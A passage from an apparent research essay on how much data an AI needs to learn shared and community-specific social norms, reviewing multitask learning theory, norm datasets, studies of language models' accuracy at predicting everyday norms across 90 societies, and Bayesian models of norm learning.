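Finally, suppose each society has 200 rules that are found in no other society and that nothing else predicts. These rules add 18,000 numbers, however the other rules are structured.

| Structure | Shared part | All residuals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No common pattern | 0 | 90,000 | 90,000 |
| Ten dimensions | 11,000 | 900 | 11,900 |
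| One dimension | 2,000 | 90 | 2,090 |
| Ten dimensions and 200 local rules each | 11,000 | 18,900 | 29,900 |
| One dimension and 200 local rules each | 2,000 | 18,090 | 20,090 |

If the 1,000 average judgments stand in for the core, the union is between 2 and 90 times as large. With one dimension and 200 local rules per society, the local rules make up 90% of the total, so the total would be at least 18,000 whatever else was discovered about the common acts. Even this figure is too low, because a rule about an act outside the 1,000 must specify the act as well as whether people approve of it.

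Describing real norms probably takes more than one dimension. In the Global Study of Everyday Norms, individualistic morality predicted how permissive a society is overall, but it was much less predictive of how a society judges particular acts. The larger unknown is how many purely local rules a society has, because the survey used a common grid that left such rules out.

A computer can easily store a list of any of these sizes, since 90,000 numbers take up less space than a photograph. But someone has to observe the judgments first, so the number of observations matters more than the length of the list.

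### How many examples a learner needs

Baxter (2000), in *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning*, derived a sum of the same form for learning several related tasks. The learner meets many tasks of one kind, such as recognising different people's faces, and looks for features that help with all of them. Here, each task would be learning one community's norms. Let n be the number of communities, W the number of adjustable values in the shared features, and k the number of features. Baxter proved that, for a fixed accuracy, a number of examples per community proportional to k + W/n is enough. The total is then proportional to nk + W, where W corresponds to the shared description and k to one residual.

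With the numbers from the ten-dimensional example, each society would have to supply data in proportion to 10 + 11,000/90, or about 132, instead of 1,000 if researchers studied it alone. The reduction depends on how much the societies have in common. Data from other societies do not help if there are no shared features to learn, but when everything to be learned is shared, the amount of data needed from each society falls in proportion to the number of societies.

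Baxter's guarantee applies to the average over tasks, and he points out that performance on some of them could still be very bad. If the shared features allow an average error of 2%, as many as one community in ten could have an error of 20%. He also assumed that the tasks the learner trains on are a random sample of those it will meet later. Data on norms violates this assumption, because it is far more likely to include communities that write a great deal or whose members answer online surveys. The grandmother's community may hardly write about its funerals.

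Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin (2020), in *On the Theory of Transfer Learning*, proved a similar result for a wide range of learning methods. If C(H) is the complexity of what t tasks share and C(F) is the complexity of what is particular to one task, the data needed for all t tasks grow with C(H) + tC(F). Once the learner has a good estimate of the shared part, the data needed for a new task grow only with C(F). *Meta-learning of shared linear representations beyond well-specified linear regression* (2025) describes the same benefit when r shared dimensions are known. A new task then needs well over r examples, but fewer than it would take to learn the dimensions again.

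These savings depend on conditions that norms meet only in part. Tripuraneni and colleagues assume that all tasks share one representation. The survey suggests this is plausible for laughing and eating in public, but not for clan taboos. They also assume that every task presents the same mix of cases, but herders have to settle quarrels over grazing that never arise in a city. The training tasks must also be diverse enough to cover everything that is shared. A learner trained on thirty European countries might never find out that societies differ in how they treat a wife's mother.

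Cai, Chakraborty and Kpotufe (2026), in *The Geometry of Multitask Learning*, show how much a lack of diversity slows learning. In the models they study, the speed of learning the whole shared structure depends on whichever part of it is weakest in the data. In one example, all but one of T tasks follow the same pattern. If each task supplies n examples with d variables each, and T is not much larger than n, the error in finding both patterns shrinks in proportion to √(d/n). This rate does not depend on T, so data from 89 societies do not help reveal a pattern found only in the ninetieth. When T is much larger than n, the error grows to about √(dT/n²), so adding more ordinary societies makes the rare pattern harder to detect.

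*Sample-Efficient Personalization* (Pal, Varshney and colleagues, 2022) contains the model closest to the example with local rules. The model is meant for making recommendations to millions of users who each supply little data. It describes each user by a position on r dimensions common to everyone, plus k individual peculiarities. In a simplified setting where the data fit the model, the paper's algorithm recovers all of these if the number of examples per user grows with k or with the cube of r, whichever is larger. More users help it find the common dimensions, but each user must still supply about k examples. If societies resemble these users, one with 400 rules of its own will eventually have to supply twice as much data as one with 200, however many other societies take part.

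Together, these theorems support the narrower target when communities differ along a few common dimensions, because each additional community's norms then take little extra learning. When norms are purely local, the theorems support the reply, because nothing learned elsewhere makes a community's norms easier to learn.

### What adding languages suggests about adding cultures

Researchers have measured how adding languages affects an AI model's performance, which is roughly analogous to adding cultures. *ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2025) reports 774 training experiments on models with up to 8 billion parameters (the values adjusted during training), using text in more than 400 languages. A model of fixed size tends to get worse at each language as developers add others, an effect known as the curse of multilinguality.

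Longpre and colleagues estimated how much more data and computation a developer would need to avoid this. To serve four times as many languages without getting worse at any of them, a model must be 1.4 times as large and train on 2.74 times as much text in total. This is 32% less text per language, because training on one language helps the model with others. Training still takes about 3.8 times as much computation, nearly in proportion to the number of languages. If the same trend held from one language to 90, the developer would need about 26 times the text and 79 times the computation.

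Languages helped each other most when they belonged to the same family or used the same script, while Urdu and Pashto interfered with every other language in the comparison. One language could also help another without being helped in return. By analogy, a culture with close relatives in the training data might be easier to add than an isolated one.

The analogy is weak in several respects. Longpre and colleagues measured how well models predict text, and very little of the text in any language is about funeral customs. A model could become much better at Swahili without learning how Swahili speakers bury their dead. Longpre and colleagues suggest that a common script helps mainly because languages can then share fragments of words, and norms have no obvious equivalent. Many communities with different norms speak Spanish, so the number of languages is not the number of norm systems. Every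 language in the experiments also had some training text, whereas many local norms exist only in people's habits and memories.

### Why some norms resist compression

A convention can be useful even though its content is arbitrary. Drivers in a country have to agree on a side of the road, but either side works equally well, so a learner has to be told which side each country chose. History helps a little, since many former British colonies drive on the left.

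Other rules seem to have no direct use. In *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2019) call a rule important if one person's obedience directly benefits someone else, as with a speed limit, and silly if it does not, as with a dress code. They stress that silly rules are not silly to the people who follow them.

Their main example is arrow-making among the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil. The men spend at least four hours a day making and repairing arrows. They use only dark feathers, smoke every part over a grill, and keep the finished arrows warm. On nine foraging trips in one season they carried 402 arrows and used nine, and they shot most of their game with a shotgun. An AI that learned arrow-making by working out what makes an arrow fly well would leave out the smoked feathers and so break a rule the Awá take seriously. They mock the one man who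 makes overlong arrows with bright feathers, and he does not socialise with the rest of the village.

The model of pointless rules mentioned earlier comes from the same paper. Members of a group meet in pairs, one as the potential victim and the other as a bystander, and an outsider either obeys or breaks one of the group's rules. The outsider obeys only if the bystander is someone who punishes offenders. If the rule is important, the victim gains from obedience and loses from a violation. If the rule is silly, the victim neither gains nor loses, but both members still see whether the bystander is a punisher.

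Members benefit from belonging to a group only if it contains enough punishers. Silly rules are added to the important ones, so they give members more chances to find out whether it does without exposing them to more risk. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if punishers lose nothing by showing they are ready to punish, members' losses from this uncertainty shrink towards zero as silly rules come to make up nearly all the rules.

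They then simulated groups in which showing readiness reduced a member's payoff. When the reduction was 0.02 per meeting, groups with many silly rules collapsed quickly, while those with the fewest kept their size. With smaller reductions, groups with many silly rules also began to survive. When the reduction was small enough, these groups coped better than others with a false alarm about a shortage of punishers, and broke up faster when there really were too few.

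In this model, a group benefits from having many rules that take little effort to follow, whatever those rules are. It therefore has no reason to choose the same ones as its neighbours. If real groups work this way, we should expect large residuals that no general theory of human welfare could predict.

The Awá example also suggests a limit to this argument. The Awá associate bright feathers with religious ritual, spirits and ancestors, and they associate making fire and cooking with masculinity and divinity. An outsider who knew these associations could probably guess some of the arrow rules and perhaps others about food or dress. A community's silly rules may therefore predict one another even if nothing outside the community predicts them, and 200 local rules could be described much more briefly than by listing each one. Members also have to learn the rules, mostly without writing them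 down, which presumably limits how many unconnected rules a community can keep.

### How many communities there are

All these sums depend on how many communities are counted, and there is no natural place to stop. The survey's 90 societies were mostly countries, but religious minorities, professions, schools, street gangs and families have norms too. The granddaughter's family, for example, may expect the eldest grandchild to speak last even if no other family on the street does.

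Smaller groups usually have smaller residuals, because a family's norms can be described by how they differ from its town's. But there are so many small groups that their residuals can still make up most of the total. If a billion families each had five rules of their own, those rules would take five billion numbers, compared with 29,900 for the 90 societies with ten dimensions and local rules. The size of the union therefore depends mostly on which groups one counts.

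Counting families makes premise 4 easier to defend but less interesting. The union is then certain to be enormous, but nearly all of its rules matter to only a handful of people, and the granddaughter's assistant could ask her about her family's rules when it needs them. The reply is more convincing when it relies on communities large enough that a stranger would be expected to know their customs.

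Many small communities may also have nearly the same norms. *Learning with Shared Representations* (2024) treats clustered tasks as a special case of tasks with a shared representation, so a learner could describe each cluster once and then note the exceptions. It would still have to work out which communities belong together, and the data may not be enough to tell. In *When More Data Doesn't Help*, Hanneke and Xu (2026) studied learning from many sources of data, some much less informative than others. They proved that with enough sources, no method that relies on the data alone can always do as well as one that uses knowledge of which sources to trust. This holds however many examples each source provides, even when all the sources agree on the right answer.

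The theorem requires the number of sources to grow exponentially with the number of examples from each, so it is largely irrelevant to 90 well-studied countries but could matter for a billion families that each supply a dozen examples. It also describes the worst case. An earlier result in *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for MultiTask Learning* (2020) shows that pooling all the data works well when the sources are equally large and at least half of them are close enough to the target. Pooling could therefore work well for a community with ordinary norms. If a community's norms are unusual, the learner might need outside information, such as religion, language or history, to identify related communities.

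Communities also overlap, so the total depends on whether their norms simply add up. Suppose there are 200 countries and 500 professions. If a nurse in Lagos follows Nigerian norms plus nursing norms, 700 residuals cover everyone. If every combination has norms of its own, there are 100,000. *NORMBANK* (Ziems, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of norms that don't add up. It is usually fine to drink soda while working, and fine for a waiter to drink soda, but not for a waiter to drink soda while working.

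NormBank is a collection of 155,000 such norms, covering 129 settings and 928 roles. Ziems and colleagues used the language model GPT-3 to suggest roles and behaviours, then asked crowdworkers in the United States to describe circumstances in which each behaviour would be expected, acceptable or unexpected. NormBank was large for 2023 but covers a tiny part of the possible combinations. It has about 113 behaviours for each setting, and it lists 404 features of the surroundings and 578 personal attributes. Choosing just one setting, behaviour, feature and attribute already gives about 3.4 billion combinations, or about 22,000 for every norm in the collection. Most of these combinations surely make no difference to what is appropriate. Models trained on NormBank could also extend it to new situations with some success, partly by recognising similar roles in different settings, so even norms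 that don't add up are partly predictable.

The quality of the entries is also a problem. When other people checked a sample, a majority judged only about half of the entries fully correct. Ziems and colleagues attribute some of the disagreement to differences in what people know. One annotator, who probably knew the tradition of honouring one's ancestors at Cambodian New Year, marked it as normal, while another, who did not know the tradition, marked it as unexpected. Some of the rejected entries may therefore be right. A larger collection would need judges from every community it covers, and finding them could cost more than storing or processing what they report.

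## Testing what current AI models know of shared and local norms

Ziems and colleagues paid people to write norms down one by one. Large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT, may have learned many norms without such a list, because they train on enormous amounts of text in which people describe and complain about one another's behaviour. Researchers test this by asking a model how people in a given country would judge an act and comparing its answer with survey results. Models predict judgments in the United States very well but are much worse at predicting how countries differ.

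### American norms

In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) used 555 scenarios, such as laughing at a job interview, that each paired one of 37 behaviours with one of 15 situations. In an earlier survey, 555 Americans had each rated 50 of these scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). The researchers asked GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model that has since been retired, to estimate the average rating for each scenario.

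The model's estimates explained 89% of the variation in the average ratings. They were off by a mean of 0.68 of a point, a smaller error than any of the 555 participants made. Participants were at a disadvantage because they could only answer in whole numbers, but the model still came closer than 553 of them when the researchers rounded its estimates. Three models from later in 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, came closer to the average ratings than 98% to 99.5% of participants, depending on the model.

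This comparison favours the models, because they predicted the average rating while each participant gave a personal one. Someone who sees nothing wrong with cursing in a bar may know that others object, yet the comparison counts the gap between their rating and the average as an error. Strimling and colleagues reply that when people rate appropriateness, they mostly report what they take the shared norm to be. That is plausible for belching in a lift but less so for praying aloud in class, where people may know the prevailing norm and reject it.

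The same group addressed this problem in a 2026 follow-up, *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms*, by having 320 people also estimate the population's average rating. Six models still clearly outperformed the average person. Many people called an act simply right or wrong even when asked for an average, so some of the models' advantage may come from giving moderate numbers. People made different mistakes from one another, and these largely cancelled out when the researchers averaged their estimates. Averaging several models' estimates helped little because the models made similar mistakes. Combining people's and models' estimates worked better than using either alone, so Americans' collective estimates contain some information about their norms that the models' estimates lack.

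The earlier study gives examples of these shared mistakes. Participants rated reading in church at about 6.4, but GPT-4.5 estimated 2.7, and Claude Sonnet 4's estimate was also about four points too low. Strimling and colleagues suggest that participants thought of hymns and scripture, while the models treated reading as a private distraction. All four models also rated mumbling at the cinema too harshly, though this is probably the politest way to talk there. A developer who used one model to check another's judgment could easily miss such errors.

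The argument from local norms rests on the assumption that an AI can learn a community's norms as people do. These studies largely support that assumption for the average norms of a country that produces a lot of English text.

### The same test in 90 societies

In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) extended the test to the 90 societies and 150 combinations of behaviour and situation in the Global Study of Everyday Norms. They asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate the average rating in each society, on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5.

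A model can be wrong about the size of the differences between societies, their pattern, or both. Suppose a survey measures how acceptable people in four societies find singing on a bus, and two models estimate the results.

| | Society A | Society B | Society C | Society D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | −1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| First model | −0.75 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Second model | −0.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 | 0.5 |

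The first model puts the societies in the right order, and its estimates have a correlation of 1 with the survey, but their spread is only 0.5 times the survey's. The second model's estimates have the same spread as the survey's but are unrelated to which societies are stricter, so their correlation with the survey is 0.

The real models had both problems. Averaged over the 150 combinations, the spread of their estimates was 43–49% of the survey's, and the correlation across societies was 0.23–0.33. Correcting for chance variation in the survey raises the relative spread to 47–54%. Correcting for chance variation in both the survey and the models' answers raises the correlation to 0.26–0.40.

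| Model | Spread between societies, relative to survey | Correlation across societies | Correlation within a society | Average error, in points | Respondents further from the local average than the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.83 | 0.68 | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 58% |

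The correlation within a society measures how well a model orders the 150 combinations for one country. It is high for all four models, but people everywhere rank the combinations in much the same order, so a model could achieve this largely by applying one worldwide ranking to every country.

The last column again compares the models with individuals, and the tasks are again mismatched. In a typical society, GPT-5 came closer to the local average than 55% of respondents did, whereas it beat 99% of participants in the American study. The two figures come from different surveys, so culture may not explain all of the drop. Results also varied widely between societies, with GPT-5.4 beating 2% of respondents in one and 92% in another.

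Claude Opus 4.6 had the smallest average error and beat more respondents than any other model did, but it had the lowest correlation across societies. Its advantage probably comes from using the rating scale more like people do, rather than from greater knowledge of particular societies. A developer who chose a model by average error alone would pick the one that was worst at telling societies apart.

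### Which differences the models capture

The models do much better on some behaviours than others. GPT-5's correlation across societies was 0.62 for kissing, 0.58 for flirting and 0.42 for cursing, but only 0.12 for bargaining, 0.11 for reading a newspaper and 0.07 for talking. It was 0.28 for singing, which matters at the grandmother's funeral. The order was similar for the other models.

The behaviours near the top tend to be those that many respondents called vulgar. Vulgarity predicted the models' accuracy even after Eriksson and colleagues adjusted for how much societies differ over each combination. They first found this pattern in GPT-5, then correctly predicted it for the other three models. Inconsiderateness and lack of sense did not show the same pattern. One possible reason is that people write more openly about cultural differences over kissing than over newspapers, though 15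 behaviours are too few to be confident. If this is right, models learn the local norms that people discuss but miss those that nobody thinks to mention, including much of what the granddaughter left unsaid.

Errors were also smaller for societies that score higher on the United Nations' Human Development Index, which combines income, education and life expectancy. The correlations ranged from −0.52 to −0.77 after the researchers removed each society's overall difference in strictness. Two features of more developed societies may explain this pattern without the models knowing rich countries better. Average ratings in these societies differ more from one combination to another, and the models tend to exaggerate such contrasts everywhere, so their estimates fit these societies better. These societies also have norms closer to the world average. When Eriksson and colleagues accounted for both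 features, most or all of the relationship with development disappeared. But development and the spread of ratings are so closely related that the researchers could not cleanly separate their effects.

Prompting in the local language helped a little. In a smaller test with 16 societies and 30 combinations, it raised the correlations by 0.04 to 0.12 and removed between 22% and 69% of the shortfall in spread. The researchers also asked about Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey in each of the four national languages and compared the results with English prompts. Using each country's own language nearly doubled the spread of Claude Opus 4.6's estimates, but they followed the real differences no better than with English prompts. Algeria and Saudi Arabia are an especially useful comparison because both used the same Arabic questionnaire. None of the models reproduced the measured differences between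 them, in English or in Arabic.

When the prompt named no society, three models gave answers closest to those they gave for the United States. Claude Opus 4.6's answers were closest to those it gave for Australia, with the United States second. Yet these default answers were not especially close to what Americans said in the survey. The United States ranked between 4th and 24th of the 90 societies in closeness, depending on the model. An assistant that does not know which society a question is about may therefore apply norms that do not quite fit any country.

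The models were also poor at estimating how norms had changed. The researchers asked them to estimate ratings for the present and for twenty years earlier in the 26 societies with data from both surveys. Gemini 3.1 Pro got the direction of change right for 65% of the combinations, compared with 56% for always guessing that norms had loosened. The other three did no better than that guess. Without the combinations involving headphones, whose growing acceptance is well known, their estimates of change had essentially no relation to the changes the surveys measured.

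### What local knowledge adds

To see how much these failures matter, we can compare the models with someone who knows nothing about any particular society and gives each one the worldwide average. Eriksson and colleagues do not report that person's error, but we can estimate it from their other results. The models' estimates for one combination had a standard deviation of 0.25 to 0.29 points between societies, which was 43% to 49% of the survey's, so the survey's standard deviation must have been about 0.6 points. If societies' ratings follow a bell curve, their average distance from the mean is about 0.8 standard deviations, so the worldwide average would miss a society's rating by about 0.5 points.

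All four models had larger errors than this, between 0.68 and 0.93 points. The comparison is unfair because the worldwide average comes from the survey, and the models did not have it. Much of their error came from how they used the rating scale. On average, they rated acts 0.19 to 0.64 points less acceptable than respondents did, and their ratings within a society were spread 1.3 to 1.6 times as widely. A developer could correct both mistakes with one worldwide set of ratings, without learning anything about individual societies.

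Even perfect knowledge of every society would still leave some measured error, because the survey's averages are uncertain. Chance differences in who answered account for about a fifth of the variation between societies, which corresponds to an error of about 0.2 points. For the acts in this survey, knowing a society perfectly would therefore reduce the error by about 0.3 points compared with knowing only the worldwide average, on a scale five points long. This gain is small on average but matters more for borderline acts.

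A model's local adjustments help if replacing its 90 estimates for a combination with their average would raise its mean squared error. By the formula for the variance of a difference, this happens only if the model's correlation with the survey across societies is more than half the ratio of its spread to the survey's. For GPT-5, the average correlation is 0.27 and half the average ratio is about 0.25, so its adjustments would hardly help for a combination with these average values. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 are also close to this threshold, and only Gemini 3.1 Pro is clearly above it.

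These are rough calculations based on averages, and the model does better in some cases. For kissing, where the correlation is 0.62, GPT-5's adjustments help unless they exaggerate the differences between societies by more than about a quarter. The correlations also tend to be higher where societies differ more, and good adjustments matter most there. But for talking or bargaining, an assistant might do just as well to ignore the model's adjustments for the country.

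### Why the estimated differences are so small

Eriksson and colleagues offer three explanations for why the models make societies look too similar. The models may contain little information about particular societies, the prompts may fail to draw it out, or the models may be bad at turning it into numbers. The researchers do not claim to know which is right, and all three may play a part. If the information is missing, someone has to gather it from each community, which is the concern raised in the reply, but if the models already have it, better prompts or a small amount of further training might be enough.

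Poor use of numbers cannot be the whole explanation. The models exaggerated the contrasts within a society, so they do not simply avoid large differences. The results were also much the same on a scale from 0 to 100. If a model's only error were to halve every difference, its correlation would still be perfect, as in the invented example. A test could avoid the rating scale by asking in which of two countries people object more to singing on a bus. If the models did much better at such comparisons, the scale would be a large part of the problem.

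The evidence on prompts is less clear. Asking directly how appropriate an act is in a country, without mentioning survey respondents, raised the correlation for three of the four models but never above 0.31. Naming university students, who made up most of the sample, raised GPT-5's correlation only from 0.28 to 0.30. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the two models that reasoned before answering in the main test, had the highest raw correlations, but GPT-5's lead over GPT-5.4 disappeared after correcting for chance variation. The researchers did not test the effect of reasoning separately or give the models examples of real ratings.

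A stronger test would be to train a model on the ratings from 60 societies and have it predict those from the other 30. If the model already had knowledge of those 30 societies but couldn't express it, the training should improve its predictions for them too. But the training might also improve them by teaching the model general patterns that it applies to similar countries. *Same flavours, different taste buds* (Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues, 2026) examines norms for 19 morally contentious behaviours in 42 societies. It predicts 76% of the variation from how much moral concern a behaviour evokes, the type of concern, and how sensitive each society is to each type. Some of this variation must be between behaviours rather than societies, but a simple formula can clearly predict much of it. The trained model would therefore have to predict the 30 societies' ratings better than a formula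 based on each country's region, religion and moral values. If it did no better, the training had probably taught it patterns that the formula also captures, and there would be little sign that it had hidden knowledge about each society.

The survey's unrepresentative samples and national differences in how people use rating scales may also explain some of the gap. A model could know a country's norms well and still fail to predict the ratings its people give. Eriksson and colleagues calculate that even a model with perfect estimates of the true averages would reach a correlation of only about 0.90, because chance affects who answered the survey. That is still far above 0.33, but the calculation does not account for national differences in using the scale.

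Developers have since released newer models. The researchers used some of them, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6, to help write or check their paper, but did not test them on the survey. GPT-5.4 did no better than the older GPT-5, but this is weak evidence about whether newer models do better, because GPT-5.4 answered without reasoning first.

### Norms that someone has written down

Models look more knowledgeable when researchers test them on norms from reference works. *CultureForest* (2026) contains 5,378 questions about everyday life in 53 countries and regions. Its norms come from Cultural Atlas, a website with expert-checked descriptions of national customs. One such norm is that bargaining is a common and acceptable way to negotiate in Afghan business meetings. Each question describes a situation in which three norms apply and offers four responses, only one of which respects all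 three.

The same questions come in three forms. In the easiest, the model picks the best of the four responses, and all the leading models scored above 90%. In the second, the model judges each response separately as appropriate or not and must get all four right, and the leading models scored only 25% to 53%. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, scored 96% on the first form and 51% on the second.

The strict scoring makes this drop look larger than it is. A model that judged about 84% of responses correctly would get all four right only half the time, if its mistakes were independent. Still, assistants rarely receive four ready-made plans, one of which is sure to be acceptable. The granddaughter's assistant would have to decide whether its own plan was good enough.

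The hardest form comes closer to this, because the model must write its own response. A small AI model trained for this task then checks whether the response satisfies, violates or avoids each of the three norms, and combines the results into a score from −100 to 100. The leading models scored between 33 and 60, and each model's best and worst countries were 72 to 89 points apart. Some of that gap is due to chance, because each country has only about 100 questions. The gap was far smaller in the multiple-choice form, at 11 to 29 percentage points, so multiple-choice tests can understate how unevenly a model serves different countries.

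*CultureForest* concludes that models have substantial cultural knowledge but often fail to use it. Longer reasoning brought only limited gains. This gives some support to the explanation that the problem is drawing knowledge out, at least for well-documented norms. The finding is weaker evidence about the ratings in the 90-society test, because Cultural Atlas includes only customs that someone thought worth explaining to outsiders. Models may also have seen its pages in training.

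Both tests treat a country as if it had a single set of norms. *Whose Norms?* (Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea, 2026) used a benchmark called PACT to compare judgments by people and models across countries and social settings. The country and the situation affected judgments more than the age or gender of the people involved. But people in the same country also disagreed with each other, which the researchers see as a sign that one national label cannot represent everyone.

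### Comparing shared and local knowledge

The dispute would be easier to judge if the same model's knowledge of shared values and local norms were measured in the same units. The 90-society test comes closest to this. It uses the same ratings to measure two correlations. The correlation within a society, which mostly reflects the ranking of acts shared worldwide, is between 0.83 and 0.87. The correlation across societies, which reflects local differences, is between 0.23 and 0.33. On these acts, the models know the shared ranking far better than the local differences.

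However, the two correlations are not equally hard to achieve. The combinations range from kissing at a funeral to talking at a party, whereas societies differ much less about any one combination. Very different things are easier to put in order than similar ones, so the gap between the correlations probably exaggerates the gap in knowledge. Comparing errors in scale points would be fairer. Researchers could divide each model's error into error about the worldwide average and error about local departures from it. By the estimate above, the first part may be surprisingly large, because the models' ratings are well off the worldwide level even though they put the combinations in the right order.

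The comparison also covers only norms. It shows models know the shared part of everyday norms better, but it doesn't measure how well they know the principles behind norms or what people would value on reflection. A study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, described in *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026), did ask models about moral values. The models tended to overestimate the moral concerns of people in Western countries and underestimate those of people elsewhere. So models also misjudge differences in values between societies, but scores for moral concern can't be compared directly with ratings of everyday behavior such as singing on a bus.

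The Global Study of Everyday Norms could support a more direct comparison. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* explains that the same participants answered questions about their values, including equality between men and women. Researchers could ask a model to predict both sets of answers for each society, then test whether it predicts a larger share of the differences between societies for values than for everyday norms. This would reveal little about values that everyone shares, because a value held equally in all 90 societies produces no differences to predict.

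## Learning a community's norms when a request calls for them

An AI that serves everyone could learn a community's norms when a request calls for them, rather than learning every norm system in advance, as the reply assumes it must. It could work out which community the request concerns, infer the relevant norms from a few cues, ask if it is still unsure, and then act. People learn norms in a similar way. A caterer who moves abroad arrives without a list of local customs, watches what others do, asks a colleague when unsure, and after a while gets most things right.

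If a model could reliably learn a community's norms when a request calls for them, the total number of norms across all communities would matter much less than how much the model has to learn for one request. Current models know so little about how societies differ, but that would matter less too.

### Finding out whose norms apply

Identifying a community takes very little information. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Picking out one of 90 equally likely societies takes log₂ 90, or about 6.5 bits, so seven well-chosen yes-or-no questions are always enough. An assistant that has already learned every society's norms needs only these few bits to find the right ones. Otherwise, it can use the society's name to search for the norms, but it still has to learn them.

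An assistant often has to guess the community from noisy cues. Suppose all 90 societies are equally likely at first, and the granddaughter's surname is 20 times as common in one society as in each of the others. The probability that her family comes from that society is then 20/(20 + 89), or 18%. A second cue of the same strength, perhaps a dish she mentions, raises it to 82%, and a third to 99%. This calculation assumes the cues are independent. When two cues reflect the same ancestry, as a surname and a language often do, the second adds less.

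A request may also involve several communities. Suppose the granddaughter lives abroad, and half of the sixty guests belong to her grandmother's community, which sings after a burial. The other half are her late grandfather's relatives, who keep silent. The hall is in a town where neighbours expect quiet after ten. There are 4,005 ways to choose two societies out of 90, so identifying both traditions takes about 12 bits, which is still very little. Deciding which tradition governs which part of the evening is harder. Presumably the grandmother's customs determine the prayers, each guest's own customs determine what that guest may eat, and the town's norms determine when the music stops. But the two families might disagree about which customs apply where, and the assistant could know both sets of customs perfectly without knowing who should give way.

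Groups also lack clear boundaries. The grandmother may have belonged to a religious minority within her country, and her relatives abroad may have kept some of its customs and dropped others. An assistant can partly avoid this problem by learning about the guests themselves. If it finds out that three of the aunts never drink, it can plan for that without knowing whether the reason is religion, region or health.

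### How people infer a rule from a few cases

*Rethinking Norm Psychology* describes a model in which people learn a local norm by noticing cues that it exists, inferring its content and remembering it. In this model, innate biases make some norms easier to notice and remember than others. An AI doesn't inherit these biases, so it would have to acquire similar ones from its training.

Bayesian learning describes mathematically how a learner can infer a norm from a few cues. The learner starts with a probability for each candidate rule. After each observation, it multiplies each rule's probability by how likely the observation would be if that rule held, then rescales the results so they add up to one. The philosopher Shaun Nichols argues in *Rational rules* that general-purpose statistical learning of this kind can explain important features of human norms, such as why people often take a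 rule to forbid causing a bad outcome but not to forbid allowing it.

People can also learn what kind of rule to expect. In experiments described in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, participants who had learned three rules that covered both causing an outcome and allowing it expected a new rule to cover both too. Participants who had read laws that punish accidents were more likely to think that a new rule covered accidents. An assistant could similarly use a few known customs to narrow down what a community's other customs might be, and so need fewer examples.

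A learner must also infer whom a rule applies to, usually without being told whom it leaves out. *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, by Nichols, Kumar and colleagues, proposes that people make such moral distinctions using the size principle, which favours the narrowest hypothesis that fits the evidence. The principle also helps explain how people learn words. Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2020) illustrate it with dice in *When in Rome, do as Bayesians do*. If eight rolls give 1, 1, 3, 2, 1, 2, 4 and 1, the die could have ten sides, but it more likely has four, because a four-sided die is 2.5⁸, or about 1,500, times as likely to produce that sequence.

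Norms work similarly when one group gets all the reprimands. In *Rational learners and parochial norms* (2023), Partington, Nichols and Kushnir showed 480 adults an island inhabited by two invented groups. About 35% of each group wore a ribbon. Participants saw four ribbon-wearers from one group, each labelled as breaking a rule, and judged whether a ribbon-wearer from the other group was breaking it too. The researchers varied what share of the island's population belonged to the offenders' group.

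If the rule applies only to a group that makes up a share s of the population, a random sample of four offenders is (1/s)⁴ times as likely as if the rule applied to everyone. The table shows the probability a Bayesian learner with no initial preference would assign to the rule applying to everyone, and how often participants extended the rule to the other group.

| Offenders' group, as share of population | Odds favouring a rule for that group only | Probability of a rule for everyone | Judgments extending the rule to the other group |
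|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 625 to 1 | 0.2% | 28% |
| 50% | 16 to 1 | 6% | 39% |
| 80% | 2.4 to 1 | 29% | 48% |

Participants were less willing to extend the rule when the offenders came from a smaller group, as the size principle predicts, but they extended it far more often than the unbiased learner would. Partington and colleagues infer that people may start out expecting rules to apply to everyone. A single starting expectation can't fully explain the results, because if the percentages reflect how probable participants thought a rule for everyone was, their initial odds in favour of one must have been about 240 to 1 in the top row, 10 to 1 in the middle row and 2 to 1 in the bottom row. Group size therefore also affected participants less than the model predicts. They may have doubted, for example, that the four offenders were a random sample.

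A second experiment tested 120 children. Those aged seven and eight used the size of the group, while those aged five and six tended to apply the rule to everyone, whatever the group's size. So people seem able to work out the scope of a norm from four cases, but they learn to do this gradually and imperfectly. At the funeral, an assistant might learn that relatives had told off four people from the grandmother's side for wearing red, although just as many on the other side wore it. Since each side makes up half the guests, the evidence would favour a rule for the grandmother's side over a rule for everyone by 16 to 1.

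Participants had a great advantage in being told explicitly that each act broke a rule. More often, a newcomer sees only what people do. Duan, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested this harder case in *A Bayesian perspective on observers' inference of group norms*, using animations of cartoon characters, some of whom moved in a way that fitted a possible norm. Before watching, participants gave the norm a probability of about 0.5. In one experiment, their average estimate afterwards was 0.32 when a quarter of the characters they saw followed the norm, 0.57 when half did, 0.75 when three quarters did and 0.85 when all did. In another experiment, where no character deviated, seeing one character comply was enough to raise the estimate above 0.5.

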